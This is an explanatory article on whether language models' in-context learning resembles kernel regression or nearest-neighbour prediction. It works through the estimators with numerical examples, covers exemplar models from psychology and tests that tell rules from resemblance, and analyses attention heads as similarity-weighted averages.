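# Kernel regression and nearest-neighbour models of language model behaviour

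## What are kernel regression and nearest-neighbour prediction, and how could a language model resemble them?

Nearest-neighbour prediction and kernel regression are statistical methods that predict an output directly from stored examples, without deriving a formula for how outputs depend on inputs. Nearest-neighbour prediction finds the stored input most similar to a new one and copies its output. Kernel regression averages all the stored outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the new one. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the nearest-neighbour rule in 1951, and Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed kernel regression in 1964.

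Some researchers propose that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer much like kernel regression or nearest-neighbour prediction, especially when the prompt contains solved examples. In their view, much of what looks like learning from the examples is a weighted average over them.

### Language models and examples in the prompt

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, as the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) sets out. To write an answer, the system picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the model's weights, the billions of adjustable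 numbers inside it, by training it to predict the next token across a huge body of text.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how a transformer, the usual design for a language model, converts its input into vectors, or lists of numbers, called embeddings and passes them through many layers of further arithmetic before it returns probabilities. Each vector can serve as the coordinates of a point in the model's feature space, so any two pieces of text are some distance apart. A well-trained model may place "The plot drags" and "a tedious two hours" close together even though they share no words. Training determines where the points fall and therefore which texts count as similar. Researchers call this change in the representation feature learning.

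The term in-context learning comes from the 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* quotes their definition, in which a model uses skills from training to "rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task". Much of the later dispute is about whether the model adapts to the task or recognises it. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) gives the narrower sense that is now common, in which a model with frozen weights performs a new task after receiving a few input-output examples in its prompt. Each example is called a demonstration, and the new input is called the query. For instance, a prompt might contain three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth, unlabelled review as the query. The model's next token is its answer.

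*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) describes in-context learning mathematically. A task is a function f. The prompt contains L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ equals f(xᵢ) plus some noise, followed by one more input without an output. The model must return the value of f at that input, ideally even when f never occurred in its training. This makes in-context learning a regression problem with the prompt as its dataset, and statisticians have many ways of solving such problems.

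### Copying neighbours and averaging them

Nearest-neighbour prediction needs only a list of stored input-output pairs and a measure of distance. The simplest version copies the output of the closest stored input. The k-nearest-neighbour version averages the outputs of the k closest inputs, or takes a majority vote when the outputs are labels.

Kernel regression replaces the cut-off at k with a gradual decline. A kernel K(x, xᵢ) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the prediction is

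ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The denominator makes the weights sum to one. A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly a stored example loses influence with distance. The full prediction formula is also called the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, but Turnbull and Simon, like many others in machine learning, use "kernel regression" for a related method, kernel ridge regression, whose weights can be negative.

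Suppose the store holds three points, x = 1, 2 and 3, with outputs 10, 20 and 30, and the query is x = 2.5. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the point at 1 is 1.5 away and scores exp(−1.125), about 0.325. The points at 2 and 3 are both 0.5 away and score exp(−0.125), about 0.882. Dividing each score by the total of 2.09 gives weights of roughly 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and the weighted average of the outputs is 22.7. Each output is ten times its input, and applying that rule to the query would give 25. The kernel average is lower because the point at 1 reduces it and there is no point at 4 to offset the reduction.

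At x = 6, the methods give different predictions. All three scores are now tiny, but the weights depend only on their ratios, and the point at 3 gets 97% of the total.

| Method | Prediction at x = 2.5 | Prediction at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single nearest neighbour | 20 or 30 (a tie) | 30 |
| Average of the two nearest | 25 | 25 |
| Kernel regression, bandwidth 1 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Fitted straight line | 25 | 60 |

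Kernel regression cannot reach 60 here, whatever the bandwidth. With a Gaussian kernel, the weights are positive and sum to one, so the prediction lies between the smallest and largest stored outputs.

The straight line's prediction is also a weighted sum of the stored outputs. At x = 6 its weights on 10, 20 and 30 are −5/3, 1/3 and 7/3, which gives 60. Statisticians call a predictor a linear smoother if its output is a weighted sum of stored outputs, with weights that depend only on the inputs. So finding that a model's answers are weighted sums of its examples would not show that the model averages them, because some of the weights could be negative.

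### What the bandwidth does

Shrinking the bandwidth in the three-point example to 0.3 moves the prediction at x = 2.5 to 25.0, because the two nearest points now share almost all the weight. Kernel regression with a very small bandwidth therefore becomes nearest-neighbour prediction. Widening the bandwidth to 10 gives 20.0, the mean of all the stored values, and a very large bandwidth gives that mean for any query.

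The best bandwidth depends on the noise and on how fast the true function changes. A wide bandwidth includes distant examples whose true outputs differ from the one wanted, which causes a systematic error called bias. A narrow bandwidth relies on a few examples, so the prediction would change a lot if the noise in their outputs were different. This sensitivity is called variance. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows both errors on 40 noisy points scattered around a wavy curve. At bandwidth 0.1 the estimate follows individual noisy points, and at 2.0 it flattens towards a horizontal line. At 0.5 it follows the curve well except near the ends, where all the neighbours lie on one side.

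The same chapter defines the effective number of examples in an average as one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the noise in each stored output is independent, averaging divides its variance by exactly this number. In the three-point example with bandwidth 1, the effective number is about 2.6 at x = 2.5 but only 1.06 at x = 6, because far from the data, kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel is nearly the same as nearest-neighbour prediction.

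Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, describe the two limiting cases. If the true function is constant, every difference between stored outputs is noise, so it is best to average them all. If the function changes very rapidly, distant examples can only make the estimate worse, so it is best to copy the closest one. A system trained on many tasks of one kind could in principle learn the bandwidth that suits them.

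### Two places where the examples could be

A language model could average over examples from two sources, the prompt and the training data, and readers can easily mistake claims about one for claims about the other.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that a model learns in context by comparing the query with each demonstration in the prompt, in the model's feature space, and averaging the demonstrations' labels with weights that reflect the similarity. In the film-review prompt, suppose the three demonstrations have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the labels positive, negative and positive. The total weight for "positive" is then 0.7. Attention, a component of transformers, already computes nearly this kind of weighted average, which is much of the reason for taking the idea seriously.

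Averaging over the training data is a different proposal, and one family of systems does it literally. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which adds a lookup table to an already trained model. For each position in the training text, the table holds the model's internal vector for the preceding context together with the token that came next. At prediction time the system finds the stored contexts closest to the current one and gives each a weight that falls exponentially with distance, a rule that *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) spells out. It adds up the weights behind each candidate token and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

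p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x),

where λ sets the share of the lookup. The p_kNN part is a kernel regression, restricted to near neighbours, with next tokens as the outputs. An ordinary language model has no such table. Its training examples survive only in their effect on the weights, so anyone who says that it averages over its training data is making a claim about what those weights amount to, and needs evidence of another kind.

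MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* reports a common belief that GPT-3 had probably seen something very similar to any given task in its training text and was repeating the pattern. Ekin Akyürek, whose research the article covers, suspected that such models learn new tasks from the prompt. Neither view settles whether the model averages over the demonstrations. Even if it learns a new task from the prompt, it could do so by averaging or by fitting a line.

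Some evidence suggests that transformers generalize differently from information in their weights than from information in the prompt. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) trained transformers on artificial data and tested them on combinations of features absent from the examples. The models followed a rule when the relevant information was in their weights, but went by resemblance to the examples when it was in the prompt. Pretraining on sequences that required a rule removed that tendency. These models were built for the experiment, and the language models of 2026 may not show the same difference.

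Turnbull and Simon's experiment shows how easily an observer who sees only a model's answers could mistake the procedure behind them. They gave a kernel ridge regression a fixed measure of similarity and a store of whole training prompts with their correct outputs. Each prompt contained several demonstrations and a query. With a moderate number of stored prompts, the regression predicted well on linear tasks that were not in its training data. Its answers were close to those of a line fitted to the demonstrations in the new prompt, although it only took a weighted sum over the stored prompts. Their theory predicts that with many more stored prompts, its answers drift back towards the tasks it was trained on.

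### How much a match can prove

"The model does kernel regression" can therefore mean several things, which need different amounts of evidence. The most modest is that the model's outputs resemble those of some smoother. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen-3 models of three sizes were given up to 49 pairs of numbers and asked for the output at a new input. The models' errors were well below those expected from copying the nearest demonstration, and generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, which also predicts by a kernel-based weighted sum but permits negative weights. These results are evidence against plain copying on these tasks, but weaker evidence about what the models do instead, since two predictors can have the same average error and disagree on every query.

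A stronger claim is that the model runs the algorithm internally, meaning that it computes similarity scores, turns them into weights, and uses the weights to compute a sum. Testing this requires looking at the model's internal quantities. Han and colleagues took attention weights from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, used them to average the demonstrations' labels, and compared the result with the model's answer. Even close agreement would not fully establish the claim. As Dive into Deep Learning explains, an item can receive a large attention weight and still contribute nothing if the vector it passes on is zero or if later layers discard it.

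The strongest claim is that an identified circuit, a particular set of the model's components, carries out the averaging and produces the answer. To test this, researchers have to intervene on the model. If the claim is right, changing the label vector of one demonstration should shift the answer in proportion to that demonstration's weight, and disabling the components that compute the weights should destroy the model's ability to do the task. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used interventions to study a related question. They located neurons that respond to the specific content of an everyday scenario and others that respond to its abstract structure, then disturbed each group and measured the effect on the model's answers.

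A circuit that averages will produce averaged outputs unless something downstream overrides it, but we can't infer such a circuit from the outputs alone, because other computations can produce the same ones. In the three-point example, averaging the two nearest outputs and fitting a line both give 25 at x = 2.5.

### Why it bears on understanding

Queloz and Beckmann sort the debate over whether language models understand into three camps. Some writers freely say that models understand. Others, whom they call indifferentists, think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Deflationists think talk of understanding is misplaced and that statistics or "pattern-matching" describes what the models do. A deflationary account explains a model's success by a process simpler than the understanding or reasoning it seems to show. Kernel regression is an unusually definite account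 of this kind. The Nadaraya-Watson formula implies that a model with those three stored points will never answer 60, which an experimenter can test, whereas "pattern matching" alone implies almost nothing about what a model will answer.

Calling a language model a pattern matcher leaves open which patterns it matches. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis. The patterns may track the causes of a disease or only the surface of medical language, and the doctor needs to know which. In a kernel model, that difference depends on the kernel. Pattern matching also separates machines from people less clearly than those who use the label tend to assume. Studdiford and Lupyan tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday scenarios. Both groups reliably judged that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, and both often answered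 incorrectly when the soup was on the table. In the models, the neurons tied to specific content contributed most to the human-like answers.

Language models have meanwhile achieved more that needs explaining. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found the science of AI reasoning far from settled in July, two months after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than a century. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that a formal version in the proof language Lean appeared the same day. No stored example contained that proof. A deflationist can answer that the model would average one token at a time, and that a long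 chain of small averages can end far from any stored example. That is fair, but the measure of similarity that steers each step would then have to account for most of the result.

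## How could one tell smoothing over examples from applying a rule?

A weighted average over examples has properties that follow from its formula. If a model's answers lack one of those properties, the model isn't computing that average. Finding the properties doesn't prove that it is, because a system that applies a rule can have most of them too. The tests are much easier to do on a prompt, which an experimenter can edit and run again, than on training data, where each change often means training a new model.

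### Five consequences of the formula

Below, wᵢ stands for K(x, xᵢ) / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ), the weight that kernel regression gives to the stored output yᵢ.

A kernel regression prediction can't fall outside the range of the stored outputs, which is why the three-point example can't reach 60. This limit holds for any non-negative kernel, whether Gaussian or learned by a network, because the weights are non-negative and sum to one. When the outputs are labels, any label that no stored example has gets zero probability.

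**Changed labels.** The weights depend only on the inputs, so raising one stored output yⱼ by δ raises the prediction by exactly wⱼδ, whatever the other outputs are. In the prompt with three film reviews, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the labels are positive, negative and positive. Changing the third label to negative lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6. If the second review had also been positive, the same change would lower it from 1.0 to 0.9. A fitted straight line also passes this test. A predictor fails if it uses the outputs to decide which rule to apply, and even kernel regression fails if its bandwidth depends on the outputs.

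Shuffling the examples can't distinguish smoothing from applying a rule, because neither a kernel regression's sum over the examples nor a line fitted to them depends on their order.

Removing example j and rescaling the other weights shifts the prediction by wⱼ(ŷ − yⱼ)/(1 − wⱼ). The shift is large when the example has a large weight and an output far from the prediction. In the three-point example with bandwidth 1, deleting the point at 3 lowers the prediction at x = 2.5 from 22.7 to 17.3. Deleting the more distant point at 1 raises it to 25, the rule's answer. The fitted line gives 25 after either deletion, because any two of the points determine the line.

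In a kernel average, an example with almost no similarity to the query has almost no effect on the prediction. Adding an example with score k and output y_new to a store whose scores total S moves the prediction ŷ by k(y_new − ŷ)/(S + k). Suppose we add x = 20 with output 200 to a store that holds only x = 1 with output 10. At x = 2.5, the kernel average is still 10 because the new point's score is below 10⁻⁶⁶, while a line through the two points gives 25.

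| Observation | Predictors it rules out | Predictors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An answer outside the range of the stored outputs | Nearest-neighbour prediction; kernel regression with any non-negative kernel | Ridge regression; Gaussian processes; rules |
| A label's effect depends on the other labels | All linear smoothers, including a fitted line | Predictors that use the labels to choose a task or a bandwidth |
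| A new order changes the answer | All predictors that treat the examples as an unordered set | Learners that update after each example; kernels that count position as an input |
| Deleting near examples costs no more than deleting distant ones | Smoothers with a narrow bandwidth | Rules; very wide smoothers |
| A dissimilar case of the same rule helps | Smoothers whose kernel scores that case near zero | Rules; smoothers with another kernel |

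### Why the kernel has to come first

Suppose a model answers 12 at x = 2.5 in the three-point example. Weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on the three outputs reproduce that answer. An analyst can choose such weights separately for every query, and a table of them is a kernel. So some kernel regression perfectly fits any finite list of answers within the range of the stored outputs. If the weights can be negative, the answers can also fall outside that range, provided the stored outputs are not all equal. An analyst therefore can't determine whether a model smooths over examples or applies a rule just by finding some smoother that fits its answers.

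A kernel can also contain the rule it is supposed to replace. If it scores two inputs as similar whenever their correct answers match, averaging over examples will reproduce almost any rule, and whether similarity has explained anything becomes a philosophical question.

The range limit holds for any non-negative kernel. The label and order tests also work for any such kernel, because weights that fit one set of labels must also fit every relabelling of the same inputs. But the deletion test, which researchers have applied to arithmetic, requires choosing a measure of similarity beforehand, because "near" and "dissimilar" have no meaning until the kernel is fixed. An experimenter can estimate the bandwidth from some queries and test it on others, or measure similarity in a separate task.

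### Exemplar models in psychology

Psychologists developed these tests to study people. Exemplar models hold that a person classifies a new object by comparing it with remembered objects. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that the probability of choosing a category is the object's summed similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its summed similarity to all remembered objects. This is kernel regression with outputs of 1 for members of the category and 0 for everything else. The similarity of two objects is the product of factors between zero and one, one for each feature on which they differ.

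Their example uses objects with four features, each coded 1 or 0. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The new object is 0101. It shares two features with 1111, the typical member of A, and two with 0000, the typical member of B. If all features count equally, a theory in which people compare objects with each category's typical member therefore gives even odds. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the exemplar formula gives A a 61% chance, mainly because 0101 differs from 0001 in only one feature. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, the exemplar formula accounted for people's answers better than theories that add up the evidence from each feature separately.

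Medin and Schaffer also made the kernel adjustable by letting attention change the factors, so a mismatch in colour counts for more when a person attends to colour. In the early 1960s Roger Shepard and colleagues had tried to measure similarity independently, by recording which objects people confused while learning a separate name for each. These confusions predicted categorisation errors poorly when people could easily attend to one feature and ignore another. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986, which extended the exemplar formula to continuous features, linked the naming and categorisation tasks by allowing different attention weights in each. This improved the fit, but adjustable attention also makes a model harder to refute.

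The range test needs numerical outputs, because a category can't lie above or below the range seen in training. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained 108 students to predict the length of one bar from the length of another. The training inputs ran from 30 to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the outputs were a linear, exponential or quadratic function of the inputs. For the linear group the rule was y = 2.2x + 30, so the training outputs ran from 96 to 184. After 200 training trials, the students made predictions without feedback for 45 new inputs, 30 of them outside the training range.

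The students gave answers far outside the range of outputs they had learned, and those answers followed the general shape of the function. A similarity-based model extrapolated only slightly, no matter how wide DeLosh and colleagues made its similarity function. But models that learned a single formula for the whole function also failed to match the students' answers. Students in the linear group were accurate inside the training range but answered too low beyond both ends of it, whereas a model that had learned the line would have been accurate everywhere.

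A hybrid model matched the students best. It retrieves the output of the closest training input, then extrapolates in a straight line using the slope between neighbouring examples. In the three-point example, this gives 60 at x = 6 if retrieval is perfect. So an answer outside the range of the training outputs rules out averaging with non-negative weights, but the learner may still have no rule for the whole function.

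Two of the 36 students in the quadratic group did not extrapolate. They responded to every input beyond the training range with an output from training, as a nearest-neighbour predictor would. Their performance in training and on new inputs within that range had not distinguished them from the other students.

### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test for classifiers, whose outputs have no range to exceed. Suppose a red square is a "hib", a blue square is a "fep", and the query is a blue triangle. Only colour distinguishes the labels, so a rule and overall resemblance both favour "fep". Adding a red triangle labelled "hib" keeps the colour rule consistent with every example and gives direct evidence that shape doesn't matter. But a learner that goes by overall resemblance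 shifts towards "hib", because the new example is also a triangle. With a factor of 0.3 per mismatch, Medin and Schaffer's formula gives "fep" a probability of 77% before the addition and 43% after.

The drop in accuracy after the addition measures how much a learner relies on resemblance. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this measure on predictors whose workings they knew. On points in a plane, a linear classifier lost no accuracy. Gaussian-process classifiers, which use a kernel, lost a lot, and more as the kernel's bandwidth narrowed. Small neural networks fell in between.

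Dasgupta and colleagues then trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained "film", the network correctly classified 84% of the held-out reviews that did. When the word appeared in training reviews, but only in those with the opposite sentiment to the held-out ones, accuracy fell to 30.1%. Part of this drop occurred because the word was easier to learn than the sentiment. In tests on photographs of faces, however, some loss of accuracy remained even after they allowed for differences in how easy the features were to learn. A correlation between the features was not enough to explain this loss either, since other mixtures of training images with the same correlation caused almost none.

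Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, ran the test on examples stored in a model's weights and on examples given in its prompt. They used 12-layer transformers and artificial stimuli, each made of two 32-number vectors, one per feature. In one experiment, the labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the models had to store them in their weights. The models from all ten training runs followed the rule completely on the missing combination. In another experiment, the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the models had to read them from the prompt. The query resembled examples of two labels, and these models chose each label equally often.

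The striking contrast does not show that networks in general learn rules from their training data. The networks of Dasgupta and colleagues relied partly on resemblance to their training examples, and learned from reviews and photographs, whose features are much harder to separate than two tidy vectors.

Kernel regression also does not quite predict an equal split. Chan and colleagues showed their models the example that supports the rule's answer twice as often as each of the others, to balance the labels. If s is the similarity factor for one mismatch, a kernel average gives the rule's answer a probability of 2/(3 + s), which is above one half. Without the repetition, the probability is 1/(2 + s), which is below one half. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern of results with and without the repetition. Their models clearly used resemblance, but perhaps not by literally averaging over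 every example.

They also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, using coloured shapes and nonsense labels. Language models may favour one feature from the start, so they used a control prompt containing only a red triangle labelled "hib" and a blue square labelled "fep", with a blue triangle as the query. With this prompt, the model tended to answer by colour. Adding a red square labelled "hib" made colour decisive, and the model answered by colour more often. Labelling that square "fep" instead made shape decisive, and the model answered by shape more often. The effect was smaller in a model with seven billion parameters and almost absent in one with a billion. The largest model also sometimes answered with a word that was not among the labels in the prompt, which an average over those labels cannot produce.

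Chan and colleagues took an unchanged answer pattern as the sign of pure resemblance, but kernel regression with a fixed kernel predicts a change in the opposite direction from the one they observed. Let c and f be the similarity factors for a mismatch in colour and in shape. In the control prompt, "fep" gets a share of f/(c + f). The additional red square adds cf only to the denominator, so this share should fall whatever the values of c and f, yet it rose. A smoother can reproduce the rise if c and f change with the labels in the prompt, much as a person might start attending to colour. But its weights then depend on the labels, so it is no longer a linear smoother.

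The language models in that experiment date from 2022. The trend with size suggests that the much stronger models of 2026 would follow the rule more often, though three sizes are weak evidence for a trend. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares a network with four ideal predictors on sequences generated by a fixed number of random processes. Two of the predictors infer which training process produced the prompt and predict from its known properties, while the other two estimate the next step from frequencies in the prompt alone. With an intermediate number of training processes, the network at first matched a predictor that uses only the prompt, then moved towards one that relies on the memorised processes. The same test could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about one network at two points in its training.

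## In what sense is an attention layer a similarity-weighted average?

Attention layers are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a weighted average of vectors, one per token, giving more weight to better-matching tokens. This average is the Nadaraya-Watson formula with a particular kernel, so a single head performs kernel regression by construction. Training determines which tokens count as similar and what the head averages.

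### Queries, keys and values

Wright and Gonzalez (2021) write out the calculation in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*. An attention head has three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. To update a token with vector t using tokens with vectors s₁ to sₙ, the head multiplies t by W_Q to get a query vector q. It also multiplies each sⱼ by W_K to get a key vector kⱼ and by W_V to get a value vector vⱼ. Every token gets a query vector this way, not only the query at the end of a prompt.

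The score of token j is the dot product q·kⱼ (multiply matching entries and add up the results) divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The weights are therefore positive and sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values with these weights:

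Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d).

If we write K(x, xⱼ) for the exponential of the dot product and yⱼ for the value, this becomes the kernel regression formula, with the values as the stored outputs. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) made this connection in *Transformer Dissection*, where they described attention as a kernel smoother.

However, a dot product does not measure closeness. If the inputs in the three-point example serve as the query vector and keys, and we leave out √d, which the matrices can absorb, then a new input of 1 gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, so the point at 3 gets 67% of the weight. The head's output is 25.8, although the store contains an exact match whose output is 10.

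The following identity relates the dot product to distance, with |q| for the length of q:

exp(−|q − k|²/2) = exp(q·k) · exp(−|q|²/2) · exp(−|k|²/2).

The factor containing |q| is the same for every stored item, so it cancels when the head divides by the total. If all the keys have the same length, the factor containing |k| cancels too, and the head performs kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel. Otherwise, longer keys get extra weight. In the three-point example, we can correct for this by giving each stored point the key (xᵢ, −xᵢ²/2) and the new input the query (x, 1). At x = 2.5 the scores are then 2, 3 and 3, and the output is 22.7, exactly what the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 gives.

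An earlier part of the model has to compute those squares. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, prove that a five-layer transformer can perform Gaussian kernel regression exactly. Four layers compute the squared distance between the query and each demonstration, and the fifth applies softmax and averages the labels. The same weights work for any function within a given bound and any set of points in a given region. The proof does not show that training produces such a transformer.

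### How training sets the bandwidth

Collins and colleagues worked out the best bandwidth for a single head to learn. Each token in their model holds a demonstration's input and its label. They fixed the value matrix so that the head averages only the labels, and kept the labels out of the scores. The head then learns only one matrix M, which gives demonstration i the score xᵢᵀMx for a query x. Training amounts to choosing the kernel with the smallest average error over many regression tasks.

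If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius one, the best M multiplies the dot product by a number w. Because the vectors have length one, xᵢ·x equals 1 − |xᵢ − x|²/2, so the attention layer performs Gaussian kernel regression with bandwidth 1/√w. The value of w depends on the ratio nL²/σ², where n is the number of demonstrations, L is the steepest slope a task's function can have, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. For functions made of two linear pieces in D dimensions, Collins and colleagues prove that w lies between this ratio raised to the power 1/(D + 2) and the ratio raised to the power 2/(D + 2), up to constant factors.

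The window therefore narrows when functions are steeper and widens when labels are noisier. It also narrows when the prompt is longer, because more demonstrations are likely to fall close to the query. The change is gradual in many dimensions. With D = 5, making the functions ten times as steep raises the lower bound on w by a factor of 1.9 and the upper bound by a factor of 3.7.

The bandwidth is part of the trained weights, so the head applies it to every later prompt, even when it is unsuitable. In simulations, heads trained on straight-line functions predicted cosine waves of the same steepness about as well as heads trained on those waves. Heads trained on cosine waves ten times steeper or ten times flatter than the test functions did much worse. Training helped these heads by setting how far they average, and the shape of the training functions hardly mattered.

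This result requires softmax. Without it, multiplying M by a constant multiplies every weight by the same constant, so the head can't concentrate on nearby demonstrations. Collins and colleagues prove that this linear attention, which other researchers have connected to gradient descent, has a substantial error on the two-piece functions no matter how it is trained.

### Kernels that differ by direction

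Averaging over neighbours becomes inefficient when inputs have many relevant dimensions, because few demonstrations are close to the query in all of them. Shen, Hsu and colleagues prove that, given enough training tasks, a transformer's squared error falls with prompt length at nearly the best rate any method can achieve. For functions with bounded slope, halving the error at that best rate requires multiplying the number of demonstrations by four on a two-dimensional surface and by about 2,000 on a 20-dimensional one.

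A kernel that ignores irrelevant directions reduces the problem. Collins and colleagues prove that a single head's best M ignores them for linear functions that depend on only a few directions in the input, so two inputs that differ only in the other directions get the same score. The proof requires either noiseless labels or prompts with two demonstrations. In simulations with 50 slightly noisy demonstrations, softmax heads also found the two relevant directions out of ten for quadratic and cosine functions.

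Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, looked for such kernels inside trained transformers. Each input consisted of five numbers, and the outputs depended on two directions that were the same in every task. The outputs were random polynomials of those two directions in one experiment and linear functions of them in another. The researchers then correlated the last layer's attention scores with the weights that four known methods would give the demonstrations.

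| Method that supplies the weights | Correlation, polynomial tasks | Correlation, linear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, two relevant directions | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian kernel, all directions | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Least squares, two relevant directions | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Least squares, all directions | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The transformers had clearly learned which directions mattered. On the polynomial tasks, their scores also resembled a Gaussian kernel more than least-squares weights, which can be negative. On the linear tasks, the correlations of 0.64 and 0.66 were too close to show which method the scores resembled more, since each varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

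In Shen, Hsu and colleagues' earlier experiment on smooth functions over an ordinary sphere, the correlation with a Gaussian kernel was 0.86 for prompts with four demonstrations and 0.67 for prompts with 32. The lower figure is better evidence, because four points can easily correlate by chance. Part of the decline may have occurred because the researchers used a Gaussian kernel of one fixed width, whereas Collins and colleagues' theorem predicts a narrower window for longer prompts.

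### Learning to copy the nearest neighbours

Training may not find the best weights for a head, even when we know what they are. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and it can stop at weights that are not the best. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that when gradient descent trains a single softmax layer to output the label of the demonstration closest to the query, the error falls to zero.

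The proof depends on strong assumptions. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the labels are uncorrelated, as random signs would be. The value matrix is frozen, and a single matrix replaces W_Q and W_K. All the weights start at zero except one, which starts at a large negative number. That number keeps the head from including the query's own token in the average, which has a zero in place of the missing label.

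Under these conditions, only two numbers change during training. One multiplies the dot products, and the other suppresses the query's own token. Both grow without limit, so the bandwidth shrinks towards zero and the average approaches the nearest example's label. The special starting point seems to matter only for the proof, since layers with random starting weights also learned the rule in Li and colleagues' simulations. But the correct answers in training were nearest-neighbour predictions, so the theorem shows that a layer can learn this method from examples of it. It doesn't establish whether a model trained on text would learn it too.

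Majority votes among several neighbours are harder. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, prove that no single layer of this kind can always give the majority label of the k nearest demonstrations in one pass, for odd k from three up to two less than the number of demonstrations. Take k = 3. If the softmax weights fall steeply with distance, the nearest demonstration outweighs the next two combined. If they fall gently, many distant demonstrations can together outweigh the nearest three.

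The same layer succeeds if it can produce intermediate steps before answering. Suppose k is three, and the dot products between the query and four demonstrations are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.5, with labels +1, −1, −1 and +1. The layer first selects the demonstration at 0.9, adds that demonstration's label to a running total, and adds its position marker to a new token. On the next pass, the marker lowers the selected demonstration's score by 2, to −1.1. Dot products between vectors of length one can't be below −1, so every unselected demonstration ranks above it. The layer then selects the demonstration at 0.7, followed by the one at 0.2. The total goes from 1 to 0 to −1, and its sign matches the majority label.

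Wu and Cao also prove that gradient descent learns this procedure starting from zero weights, even when training rewards only the first selection. Each pass is still a softmax average, though a very sharp one, but together the passes carry out an algorithm that a single average cannot. The intermediate steps are vectors containing exact totals and position markers, so they are much tidier than the words a language model writes when it reasons.

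### Where the identity stops

An attention head computes queries and keys with different matrices, so the score for token A attending to token B usually differs from the score for B attending to A. Interpreting a pronoun may require information from the noun it refers to, for instance, while interpreting the noun depends less on the pronoun. Classical kernel theory, which underlies Gaussian processes and kernel ridge regression, assumes that the kernel is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Wright and Gonzalez show that attention's kernel need not meet either condition, and they extend the theory to cover it.

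Despite the asymmetry, attention is still kernel regression in the Nadaraya-Watson sense, because the weights are positive and sum to one. Symmetry may not matter much in practice either. Tsai and colleagues found that transformers with symmetric and asymmetric kernels performed about equally well. Wright and Gonzalez also prove that dot-product attention can in principle learn any kernel in their broad class, so here too the kernel has to be fixed before the account can be tested.

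The range limit also applies only to a single head's values. A layer combines several heads, and their value matrices can scale or reverse what each contributes. Suppose one head averages the three-point example with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and another with bandwidth 10. At x = 6 their averages are 29.7 and 20.3. Twice the first minus the second is about 39, higher than any stored output. The result is still a weighted sum of the outputs, but some weights are negative.

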